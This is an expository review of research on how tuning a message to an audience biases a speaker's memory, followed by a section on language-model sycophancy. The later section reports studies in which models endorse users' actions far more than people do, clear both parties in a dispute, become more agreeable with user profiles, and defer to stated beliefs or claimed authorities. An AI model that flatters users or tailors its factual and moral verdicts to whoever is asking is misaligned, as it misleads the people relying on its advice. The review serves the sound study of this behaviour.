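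Higgins proposed the shared reality explanation in 1992. Higgins et al. describe two motives behind shared reality, the wish to connect with the audience and the wish to understand what Michael is really like. When both are present, a speaker who seems to share the audience's view of Michael will start to treat it as the truth about him. Someone who tunes only to be polite, or who thinks the listener is a poor judge of people, may write the same message but has little reason to rely on it later.

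Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people are motivated to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. A student who thinks Michael is decent but has just criticized him could feel better by deciding that Michael is less decent than he had seemed. A good excuse for the criticism, such as a large payment, would make this change of mind less necessary.

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem offered a simpler account, self-perception, in which people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an outsider would. A student who freely called Michael stingy may conclude that they believe it. This inference is weaker when the behaviour has an obvious outside cause. That fits Todorov's finding that explicitly instructing people to suit their message to the listener's attitude removed the bias from their judgments, although not from their memories.

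The table shows how the bias should change under each explanation if the messages are equally slanted. An out-group is a group the speaker does not belong to.

| Explanation | Audience fails to identify Michael | Audience belongs to an out-group | Speaker is paid to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and rehearsal | No change | No change | No change |
| Shared reality | Less bias | Less bias | Less bias |
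| Cognitive dissonance | No change or more bias | More bias | Less bias |
| Self-perception | No change | No change | Less bias |

Paying people therefore tests the labelling account but can't distinguish between the other three. Changing the audience, or the feedback it gives the speaker, is more informative.

### When the audience fails to identify Michael

In Echterhoff and colleagues' Cologne experiment with 65 students, the experimenter waited ten minutes after the students had finished their messages, then told some of them that Armin had picked out Michael from their description and others that he had not. Both groups had tuned their messages to a similar extent, and neither knew while writing what the feedback would be.

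When students heard that Armin had failed, their recall of the essay scored 0.16 if Armin liked Michael and 0.00 if he did not. The clear bias found after a success had almost disappeared, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant.

The labelling and rehearsal accounts cannot explain this result on their own. All the students had already chosen their labels and gone over the details, but only some had biased recall. Labelling and rehearsal may still be necessary for the effect.

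The result also suggests that tuning had not overwritten the students' memory of the essay. They gave a balanced account after a single remark from the experimenter, so they must still have had access to the less convenient details. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that people leave out information that seems irrelevant or inappropriate to the task, even when it comes easily to mind. On this view, a student who remembers both the essay and the message will draw on the message only if it seems a good guide to Michael.

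Dissonance theory does not easily explain the result either. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that the message's failure is an unpleasant consequence of a slant the student freely chose, so it should increase dissonance and strengthen the bias. A defender of the theory could reply that a failed message did no harm, so the student has less to justify. Self-perception theory explains the result less well, because learning about the failure afterwards does not change what caused the student to write the message.

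Other explanations are possible. Failure might act as a punishment that discourages people from repeating what they wrote, or it might affect their memory by putting them in a bad mood. People might also infer from failure that their description was poor, which would give them reason to distrust it whether or not they had felt any shared reality with Armin.

### Out-groups, trust and authority

Echterhoff and colleagues ran a second experiment without feedback to rule out punishment as an explanation. They told 66 university students that Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school. After testing several out-groups, they chose hairdressers because students felt little similarity to them but still tuned messages to them. Nearly all participants assumed Armin had identified Michael.

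A third experiment, with 127 students, varied both Armin's group and the feedback. The table gives the average recall scores from all three experiments, on the scale from −5 to +5.

| Experiment and audience | Feedback | Audience liked Michael | Audience disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, student | Success | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1, student | Failure | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2, student | None | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
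| 2, hairdresser | None | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3, student | Success | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3, student | Failure | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3, hairdresser | Success | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3, hairdresser | Failure | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The feedback result held up well, but the evidence about groups is weaker. In the second experiment, students showed a clear recall bias after writing to a fellow student but not after writing to a hairdresser. In the third, the bias was again smaller for hairdressers, but the difference between the two audiences was not statistically significant. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that hearing of Armin's success may have reassured students who would otherwise have doubted a hairdresser's judgment.

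Just before the recall test in these two experiments, the students rated how trustworthy Armin's judgment of other people was. In the third experiment, trust averaged about 4.6 out of 7 after success and 3.5 after failure. If failure worked only as a punishment, it is not obvious why it would lower trust in Armin. The students also rated their mood, which did not predict how biased their recall was.

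Echterhoff and colleagues then tested whether trust could explain the feedback's effect. People who trusted Armin more had more biased recall, and once the analysis included trust, the feedback no longer significantly predicted the bias. This pattern, called mediation, is what one would expect if success increases trust and trust makes people rely on their own message.

However, nobody assigned the students their level of trust. A student who privately agreed with Armin about Michael would probably think Armin a good judge of people, and would also remember Michael as Armin saw him. Trust and biased memory would then be correlated without one causing the other.

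In the third experiment, the slant of the message also predicted the slant of recall among students with high trust (a correlation of .44) but not among those with low trust (.01). The shared reality account predicts this difference, but each group had only about 30 people. Echterhoff and colleagues report the difference as significant, although a conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08.

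Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how much the audience seemed to know. In 2017 Echterhoff and colleagues reported several studies in which German students wrote to Turkish audiences. Higgins et al. explain that the students typically tuned their messages to a Turkish audience without showing any recall bias afterwards. The bias did appear when the person they described was also Turkish, presumably because the audience then seemed better placed to judge him, and when the audience was three Turkish people who shared the same opinion. When both conditions held, the students' recall was as biased as it was after writing to another German.

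The speaker's relationship with the audience may matter too, not just the audience's expertise. In *Adjusting shared reality* (2013), Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins again had people write to an out-group audience. The writers showed no memory bias when they learned of the audience's success impersonally, through the experimenter. The experimenter had also delivered the news in the 2005 experiment, where the gap for hairdressers (0.85) was not quite significant. So success alone does not reliably produce the bias when speakers feel distant from their audience.

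### Tuning for money or for fun

In 2008, Echterhoff and others directly tested the effect of the speaker's motive. They compared two groups, speakers who were paid and speakers who exaggerated for fun, with speakers who had only the standard instructions. A chart in the review by Higgins et al. gives the average scores.

| Reason for tuning | Message, audience positive | Message, audience negative | Recall, audience positive | Recall, audience negative |
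|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 1.60 | −0.50 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| Money | 2.60 | −1.60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 3.80 | −4.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

When people tuned their messages for entertainment, the messages for the two audiences differed by 8.4 points on an 11-point scale, but recall differed by only 0.02. Under the standard instructions, the messages differed by 2.1 points and recall by 0.93.

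The people who slanted their descriptions most had essentially no bias in their recall, though they should have had the most if repeating a slanted description were enough to bias memory. Higgins et al. conclude that these speakers no longer experienced their message as the truth about the target, because they had tuned it for reasons unrelated to sharing a view.

This interpretation is reasonable, but other accounts also fit. Money gives speakers an excuse for what they said, which would reduce dissonance. The payment and the instruction to exaggerate are also both outside causes, which would weaken self-perception. Very exaggerated messages may also be easier to tell apart from the original essay, though this explanation fits the paid group less well because their messages were only moderately more slanted than usual. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reason for tuning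 matters, but weaker evidence that shared reality is what the paid speakers lacked.

### Writing to two audiences who disagree

People often describe the same person to listeners with opposite opinions. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had 151 Columbia University students describe a man called James to two people, one who liked him and one who did not. Half wrote first to the person who liked him. About ten minutes after the second message, the students learned that one of the two had identified James and the other had failed.

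The students tuned to both audiences, whichever came first. Their recall then depended on which audience had identified James, averaging 0.66 when the admirer had and −0.01 when the critic had. The order of the messages made no significant difference.

This is hard to explain by rehearsal, since every student had written both a favourable and an unfavourable message. The effect was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the size in the first Cologne experiment. The study also had no group in which both audiences succeeded or both failed, so it cannot show whether people moved towards the successful audience or away from the unsuccessful one.

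Pinelli and colleagues also found that neither the tone of the message to the successful audience nor the average tone of the two messages accounted for the effect. They suggest that two opposite messages leave speakers with no consistent description to rely on, so they adopt the successful audience's opinion. If so, the phrase "saying is believing" fits only loosely, because speakers would be believing the listener rather than their own words. Pinelli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who strongly trusted an audience moved towards its view without producing a message. In the 1978 experiment, by contrast, people who expected to write a message but never did showed no bias.

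They did not measure how much the students trusted each audience, and they acknowledge that news of success might instead have drawn attention to one audience and its message, making both easier to recall. Part of the older account would then still apply, with the speaker's motives influencing which information comes to mind. *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a project in the German research unit FOR 2812, has been studying this combination of motivation and memory.

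A week later, 109 of the students recalled the essay again, and the feedback no longer had any detectable effect. The two sets of recall scores correlated only weakly (.26). This seems to conflict with the 1978 finding that recall was biased when people first tried to recall the essay two weeks after writing.

Differences between the experiments could explain this. The 1978 speakers had one audience and one message, so they had a single version to rely on when they forgot the essay. Pinelli's students had two opposite versions, and after a week they may not have remembered which listener had succeeded. Their essay also contained clearly positive and clearly negative passages as well as ambiguous ones, which may have made James harder to reinterpret. The result also warrants caution because the study, with 109 people, had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in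 the first session.

An earlier two-audience study by McCann, Higgins and Fondacaro (1991) did find that, after a week, people's attitudes to the target leaned towards those of the audience they had written to last. But it measured attitudes instead of memory, and speakers were not told that one audience had succeeded and the other had failed. Lasting bias is therefore possible, but should not be expected every time a person tunes a message.

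### Arguing for a view one does not hold

Dissonance and self-perception come from a different line of research. In induced-compliance experiments, people argue for a view they do not hold and then report their attitude. Participants in audience-tuning experiments usually have no opinion of Michael before they hear what Armin thinks, so there is less for their message to contradict.

In the best-known example, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do some very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell another person that the tasks were interesting. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who got only $1 had to find another way to justify what they had said. Bem argued that a person who praises a task for $1 looks as if they mean it, even to themselves.

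Later researchers varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that taking part is voluntary and tells the others to begin. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitude more.

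Many studies reported this result, but often with only about 20 people in each condition. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based their test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper with ten people per condition. That experiment found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for social psychology.

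For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, most of whom had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier. The experimenters randomly assigned the students to three groups. They asked two groups to write in favour of the policy, but reminded only one of them that they could refuse. They asked the third group to suggest other policies for a committee to consider, and gave it the reminder too.

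The reminder made people feel freer to refuse. Their ratings of that freedom averaged 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for those simply told to write. But it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. After writing, the two groups averaged 2.60 and 2.66 on a scale from 1 (strongly against the policy) to 9 (strongly in favour). The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.10 to 0.04, rules out effects close to those in the older literature.

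If differences in perceived choice matter as much as the classic studies suggested, a gap of two points should have had some effect, even if the students in the low-choice group still felt responsible for their essays. They may have felt responsible, since their rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale.

The students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for the unpopular policy did move people towards it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The change was small, and most of them remained firmly against the policy. Among students with an earlier rating, those who had argued for the policy under free choice moved by 1.00 point and the comparison group moved by 0.47, so about half the change had nothing to do with arguing for the policy.

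It is unclear why writing had this effect. Vaidis and colleagues found that students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the comparison group, which dissonance theory predicts and self-perception theory does not. But discomfort did not account for the change in attitude. Among students who wrote for the policy under free choice, those who felt worse were less favourable to it afterwards. This does not rule out dissonance, because changing their minds might have relieved the students' discomfort before they rated it.

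The students may have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may come up with one they find convincing, whether or not they feel any discomfort. The comparison group didn't look for such reasons, so the experiment cannot separate self-persuasion from dissonance. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to students with no opinion about the policy. These students would have no prior view to contradict, so if their attitudes moved just as much, dissonance would not be needed to explain the change. Researchers have also given language models similar essay tasks.

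### Which conditions matter most

The condition with the strongest support is the speaker's belief that the message succeeded. Experimenters varied this belief after people had written their messages, and doing so changed what they recalled in two of the Cologne experiments and again at Columbia. Armin, the supposed audience, did not exist, so only the students' beliefs about his success could have affected their recall.

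Trust probably matters too, but researchers have found it harder to isolate. The trust ratings may simply reflect people's tendency to trust those who agree with them. The 2017 experiments are more convincing because they changed how much the audience seemed to know about the target. The evidence on motive comes mainly from the 2008 experiment, where the differences in recall were striking but had several possible explanations. Higgins co-wrote all of these studies, so an independent test on the scale of the 2024 replication would be valuable.

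These conditions also overlap. Failure lowers trust, and a person who is tuning for money may not care whether the listener is a good judge. A study could separate them by telling speakers that the audience had failed for a reason unrelated to their description, such as a computer fault that deleted half of it. If the bias remained, failure would probably matter because it makes people doubt their message or audience. If the bias disappeared anyway, the experience of communicating successfully might matter in itself.

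For now, the shared reality account fits the audience-tuning experiments best. It implies that an estate agent who praises a damp flat to earn a commission is less likely to come to believe the praise than someone who praises the flat to a friend whose taste they trust and who seems to agree.

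## Do language models give different audiences different answers?

Language models adjust their messages to what the listener knows, much as people do. To find out whether the models' facts, verdicts and recommendations also change, a researcher has to compare their answers to at least two audiences. A test with only one kind of user can show that a model often agrees with those users, but not whether it would have given other users the same answers.

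### Adapting to what the listener knows

In a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, New Yorkers described pictures of their city to other people. They used names such as "Citicorp Building" with listeners who knew New York, and longer descriptions such as "the building with the slanted roof" with those who did not.

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*. They asked the models to describe 80 photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. The user claimed either to live and work in the city or to live in an isolated region outside the US and to have never been abroad.

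All three models wrote longer descriptions for strangers than for locals. GPT-4o averaged 88 words for strangers and 75 for locals, and GPT-4-turbo averaged 165 and 126 words, respectively. Proper nouns made up 3–4% of the words in descriptions for locals and 1–2% for strangers. When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description alone, the difference in length mostly disappeared, which makes sense because a local and a stranger would need about the same visual detail.

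Adjusting the description to the listener doesn't change its substance. If the local and the stranger swapped descriptions, the local might be bored and the stranger might not recognise a name, but they would still agree on what was in the picture.

People also shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on. A shape first described as a person with their arms out to the left may become "the dancer" once both speakers know which one it is. Ryskin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo describe the same five pictures three times, in a new order each time. When the user's friendly messages got shorter, GPT-4o's second reply was about 40 words shorter than its first, and GPT-4-turbo's was about 68 words shorter. When the user's messages stayed the same length, the replies shortened much less. With 16 pictures, GPT-4o's second reply was about 34 words longer.

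Ryskin and colleagues suggest that the models were mainly matching simple features of the user's messages, while people are thought to shorten descriptions to save effort. The questions also differed between the two versions. When the messages got shorter, the last one asked only whether the order had changed, which takes less to answer than how it changed. Nobody has tried the constant-length messages on people, so people might respond to them as the models did. But the experiment shows that a model can seem to adapt to a person when it is responding to something simpler in the text.

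### Early tests of changed answers

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, varied the user's biography. For example, a user might introduce themselves as a liberal or a conservative, then ask a political question with a fixed set of answers. Larger models were more likely to choose the answer that fit the user's biography.

This design can show cross-audience inconsistency directly. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives ask the same questions, and each question has one liberal and one conservative answer. A model that ignores the biographies will agree with the user exactly half the time, whatever its political slant. If it agrees more often than that, it must be giving some liberals and conservatives different answers to the same question.

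Political questions rarely have an agreed answer, so it is hard to say which of the two users the model has misled. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested models on clearly false statements. When the user gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected these statements nearly 100% of the time. When the user agreed with a false statement, all the models tended to switch and agree with it too. Although the test compared only two audiences, it is enough to show inconsistency on a matter of fact.

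The feedback test by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user says they like or dislike a text, is the closest of these to the experiments about Michael, because the text stays the same and only the audience's attitude changes. However, the students in Cologne heard about Armin's attitude in passing from someone else, whereas the models read the user's attitude in the request itself. The test is therefore better at showing that models respond to a stated attitude than whether they pick up on a subtle one.

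In the human preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people tended to choose responses that matched the beliefs the user had stated or implied. This is a reason to expect inconsistent answers, because training on that preference would teach a model to give different answers to different people, whereas training on a simple preference for liberal answers would teach it to give liberal answers to everyone.

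The preference is fairly weak, though. In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of responses to requests for advice. The responses people preferred validated the user's feelings or perspective in 38% of cases, compared with 33% for the ones they rejected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found modest overall margins.

Parikh's 2026 survey also kept the question fixed and changed what the model knew about the user. Its results suggest that the behaviour persists in newer models.

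### Do models agree with users more than people do?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people by measuring how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

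Their headline result was that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, meaning 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and models in about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, and the average difference is 48 points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points, so even the lowest model endorsed about 77% of actions. This rules out a relative increase of 49%, which would put the models' average at about 58%.

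The 49 is probably the average of the three datasets' figures, 48, 51 and 47. They don't all measure the same thing. The 51 is the percentage of Reddit posts on which models cleared the author. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned. The 47 is the percentage of harmful actions that models endorsed, and the paper reports no human rate for these.

The rates also leave out many replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because their method could not reliably classify vaguer ones. For the typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. They found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in various ways, but the 87% is not a share of all the advice the models gave.

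The comparison is good evidence that these models approved of users' actions much more readily than people did. It is weaker evidence that the models give different audiences different answers, because each model received only one person's account of each situation. A model that would have excused the same conduct no matter who described it could have had the same score.

One way to check for leniency is to compare a model's reply to a user with its judgement of the same conduct when it is not replying to that user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were often harsh in their independent evaluations. Claude put the author of the post in the wrong in 94% of evaluations, and Qwen, the most lenient model mentioned, did so in 58%. When the models replied to the user, they shifted towards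 agreeing or taking no position, and they frequently did one or the other with opinions they had only partly agreed with in the independent evaluation.

This is much harder to explain by leniency, because both judgments come from the same model. But an evaluation requires a verdict, while a reply to a user can be helpful without one. That difference could explain some of the replies that took no position, though it is less likely to explain those that moved from partial to full agreement.

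### Both sides of the same quarrel

Another way to rule out leniency is to ask a model about the same conflict from both sides. Cheng and colleagues did this in *ELEPHANT* with 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o wrote a second version of each post from the other person's side. The researchers then gave the model each version separately and told it to say only whether the user was in the wrong.

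In one pair, a mother told her daughter during an argument about birth control, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid." GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B, the worst model. The proprietary models did better than the open-weight ones, whose rates were all 49% or higher.

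When the models could reply at length, some of them did worse. GPT-5 accepted both parties' framings of the dispute in 81% of pairs, although it had explicitly cleared both parties in only 22%. Accepting both framings is not always contradictory, since each person may have left out something different. But users may well take a reply as support if it never questions their account.

This is the most direct test of whether models give different audiences inconsistent moral advice, but it has two weaknesses. First, Reddit users can decide that nobody was at fault, but the models weren't given that option. A model that blamed neither party would have had to clear both, which would have been consistent. Second, the two stories may differ in more than the narrator. GPT-4o might have softened the wrongdoer's behaviour or added an excuse, in which case the model would be judging different facts.

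Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the second weakness is serious. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer describing their own conduct. The table shows how often three models cleared both parties, and how often they emotionally validated both, before and after the rewriting.

| Model | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person | Validated both, first person | Validated both, third person |
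|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

Validation fell sharply. This was partly to be expected, because a third-person story gives the model less reason to comfort the user. But the verdicts hardly changed. If the models had cleared people mainly because they were the ones asking, rewriting the stories in the third person should have changed the verdicts substantially. It seems more likely that each version of the story favoured the person at its centre, and that the models accepted whichever version they were given.

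This may not help users much, since people who ask for advice nearly always give their own side. But it affects the explanation, because the two-sided test alone cannot show whether a model is trying to please the user or treating the user's account as evidence. Future tests could reduce the problem by having people write both versions from an agreed list of facts, and by adding a verdict that blames nobody.

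### Long conversations and stored profiles

In all these tests, the model's information about its audience came from a sentence or a short post. A regular user may reveal much more over several weeks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recruited 38 students at American colleges and had them use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students asked it whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each.

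The researchers then gave this material to five models and tested them on ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and worded them so that any of the students could plausibly have asked them. Each model answered with no earlier text, with a student's full conversation, and with a short profile of the student that a model had extracted from that conversation. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

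The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without any earlier text and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the researchers added a conversation or a profile.

| Model | No earlier text | With conversation | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
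| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

The profiles had a much larger effect than the full conversations in three of the models, even though they contained less information. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. A model could follow that instruction by being more supportive, without using any details about the student. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so they built their own profiles, and the effect in real products may be larger or smaller.

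Jain and colleagues also filled the context window with unrelated conversations from a public dataset. Sycophantic answers still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. These increases are not audience tuning, because the conversations contained nothing about the user. In Zewe's MIT News article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

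The students rated how well Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their personality, and these ratings did not predict how sycophantic the advice was. This also suggests that the models became more approving in general instead of working out what each student wanted to hear.

The advice part of the study does show inconsistency, but mainly between answers given with a user profile and answers given without one. Gemini's rate rose by 45 points on the same ten questions, so many of its answers must have changed. The researchers would have had to compare answers question by question to find out whether two students with different profiles got conflicting advice.

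The second part of the study was about politics, where the students' views did differ. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on a subject such as immigration, taxes or abortion, once with the student's conversation and once without it. The students then rated, from 1 to 4, how similar each explanation was to their own political views.

On average, adding the conversation made no significant difference, but the explanations moved closer to the students' views when the model had inferred those views accurately. Students whose politics the model described very accurately rated the explanations closer to their own views than students whose politics it could not guess, by about 0.4 points with Claude and 0.24 points with GPT 4.1 Mini. Students rated the description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude and 71% for GPT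 4.1 Mini.

This effect is closer to audience tuning because it depends on what the model can tell about the listener. It is small, and it concerns which policy the model chose to explain and how it presented that policy. A conservative and a liberal could receive accurate explanations of two different immigration policies. That can still mislead them if each comes to think theirs is the obvious policy, but the model hasn't told them contradictory things about the same policy.

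Jain and colleagues also report that the students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because the prompt was open-ended and the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Two explanations written without any conversation might have received different ratings about as often, but the study did not include that comparison.

### Why users seldom notice

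Users normally see only the answer written for them, so they can't compare it with the answers other people get. They also have little reason to check an answer that agrees with them, because it looks like the answer of a well-informed person who happens to share their view.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how people react to a model that adapts its position. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. The adaptive version then gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the consistent version kept giving both sides. Half of the chatbots in each group also complimented the user, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half used a neutral, professional tone.

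The experiment tests whether people can tell when a chatbot is inconsistent. The researchers instructed the chatbot to do this, so the result is not evidence that models do it without instructions. Participants rated how far the chatbot had changed its opinions to match theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The adaptive version averaged 4.58 and the consistent version 4.01. The difference was statistically significant, but small considering that the adaptive version argued only the user's side and the consistent version never took a side.

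The chatbot's tone affected how people interpreted its agreement. The table shows how authentic they found it, again out of 7.

| Tone | Consistent position | Adaptive position |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Sun and Wang found that agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also paid them compliments, but more authentic if it was neutral. Trust showed a similar pattern and tended to rise and fall with authenticity. The interaction between compliments and agreement was only modestly significant (p = .033), with about 56 people in each condition, so another team should repeat the experiment. If the result holds up, removing a model's flattery without making its answers more consistent could make its sycophancy harder to notice.

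People also showed less irritation and resistance with the adaptive chatbot, scoring 2.09 compared with 2.75 for the consistent one. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly on average, but the average might not show a change if supporters and sceptics who each heard their own side moved in opposite directions.

The experiments in *Science* had similar results. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o, which researchers had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated their own actions as 25% more right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. There was no neutral version, so some of this gap may exist because the disapproving version made people doubt themselves.

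In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues also counted how often participants spontaneously described the AI as objective or unbiased. Participants did so in 7% of comments on the approving version and 8% of comments on the disapproving one, a difference that was not significant. Each version's verdict on who was right was fixed before the user typed anything.

A user can run a small version of the two-sided test by opening a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, and describing the dispute as the other person would. A single changed verdict is weak evidence, because a model may give different answers to identical prompts. If the verdict repeatedly favors whoever seems to be asking, even when both accounts contain the same facts, the user has good reason to doubt the first answer.

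## Is a sycophantic model pleasing the user or treating the user's claim as evidence?

There are two common explanations for why a model gives up a correct answer when the user believes a wrong one. On the approval account, the model agrees because its training rewarded responses that people liked, and people often like agreement. On the evidence account, the model treats the user's belief as evidence about the answer and gives it too much weight, as it might with a mistaken textbook.

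If a model changes its answer once to match a user's claim, it could be pleasing the user or treating the claim as evidence. Similarly, one slanted message does not show whether the speaker tuned it for money or because they trusted the listener. But if approval drives the model's behaviour, the user should influence the answer more than other sources do, especially when the user will see it. If evidence drives it, a better-informed source should have more influence than the user, and it should not matter who reads the answer.

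### How training could teach agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each response like this:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

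Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting the user. Training raises agreement to about 40% with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. If the model had started at 1%, the same training would raise agreement to only about 3% or 7%. This training therefore produces little agreement when the model already firmly rejects the claim.

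When training optimizes the reward only weakly, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if corrections receive more on average. In experiments, such reward gaps were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. Training amplifies the gap but does not create it, so the bias must come from the reward, for example from raters' preference for agreement, which Sharma and colleagues documented.

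This explains how training can make agreement more common, but not what the trained model responds to when it agrees. The same rewards could produce a model whose answers depend on who is reading, or one that gives extra weight to users' claims regardless of who is reading. Telling these apart requires experiments on trained models.

### Claims from users and from other sources

Itai Shapira is also the first author of the main test of the evidence account. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave hard multiple-choice questions to four frontier models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna). They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible.

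They then varied which source endorsed the answer: the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool that the model itself called. Every source changed some of the models' answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than a friend or another person without credentials. The tool had an especially strong influence, but a user who merely reported the tool's answer had nearly as much influence on most models.

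The researchers also told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted the source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. In another test, the user and a credible source each endorsed a different wrong answer, and the researchers repeated the question after swapping which answer each endorsed. When models abandoned the correct answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

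The user typed most of these sentences, and someone who writes that a textbook gives the answer as B may be hinting that they want to hear B. A model could therefore follow the textbook to please the user. But pleasing the user does not explain the conflict test, in which the user openly preferred another answer, or the influence of the lookup tool, whose result did not come from the user.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in trivia questions. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" led seven of eight models to abandon 45–88% of their correct answers. The effect was usually smaller when a user claimed to be an expert and fairly sure of the same wrong answer.

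The evidence account still has to explain why the user's opinion influences the model more than a friend's does. Neither person offers any support for the claim, so the two opinions should count about equally as evidence.

### The extra weight of the user's belief

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this difference directly. They asked models to estimate the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a given country would accept it. One version of each question mentioned no opinion, another said that a person with a common first name expected the outcome, and a third replaced the name with "I".

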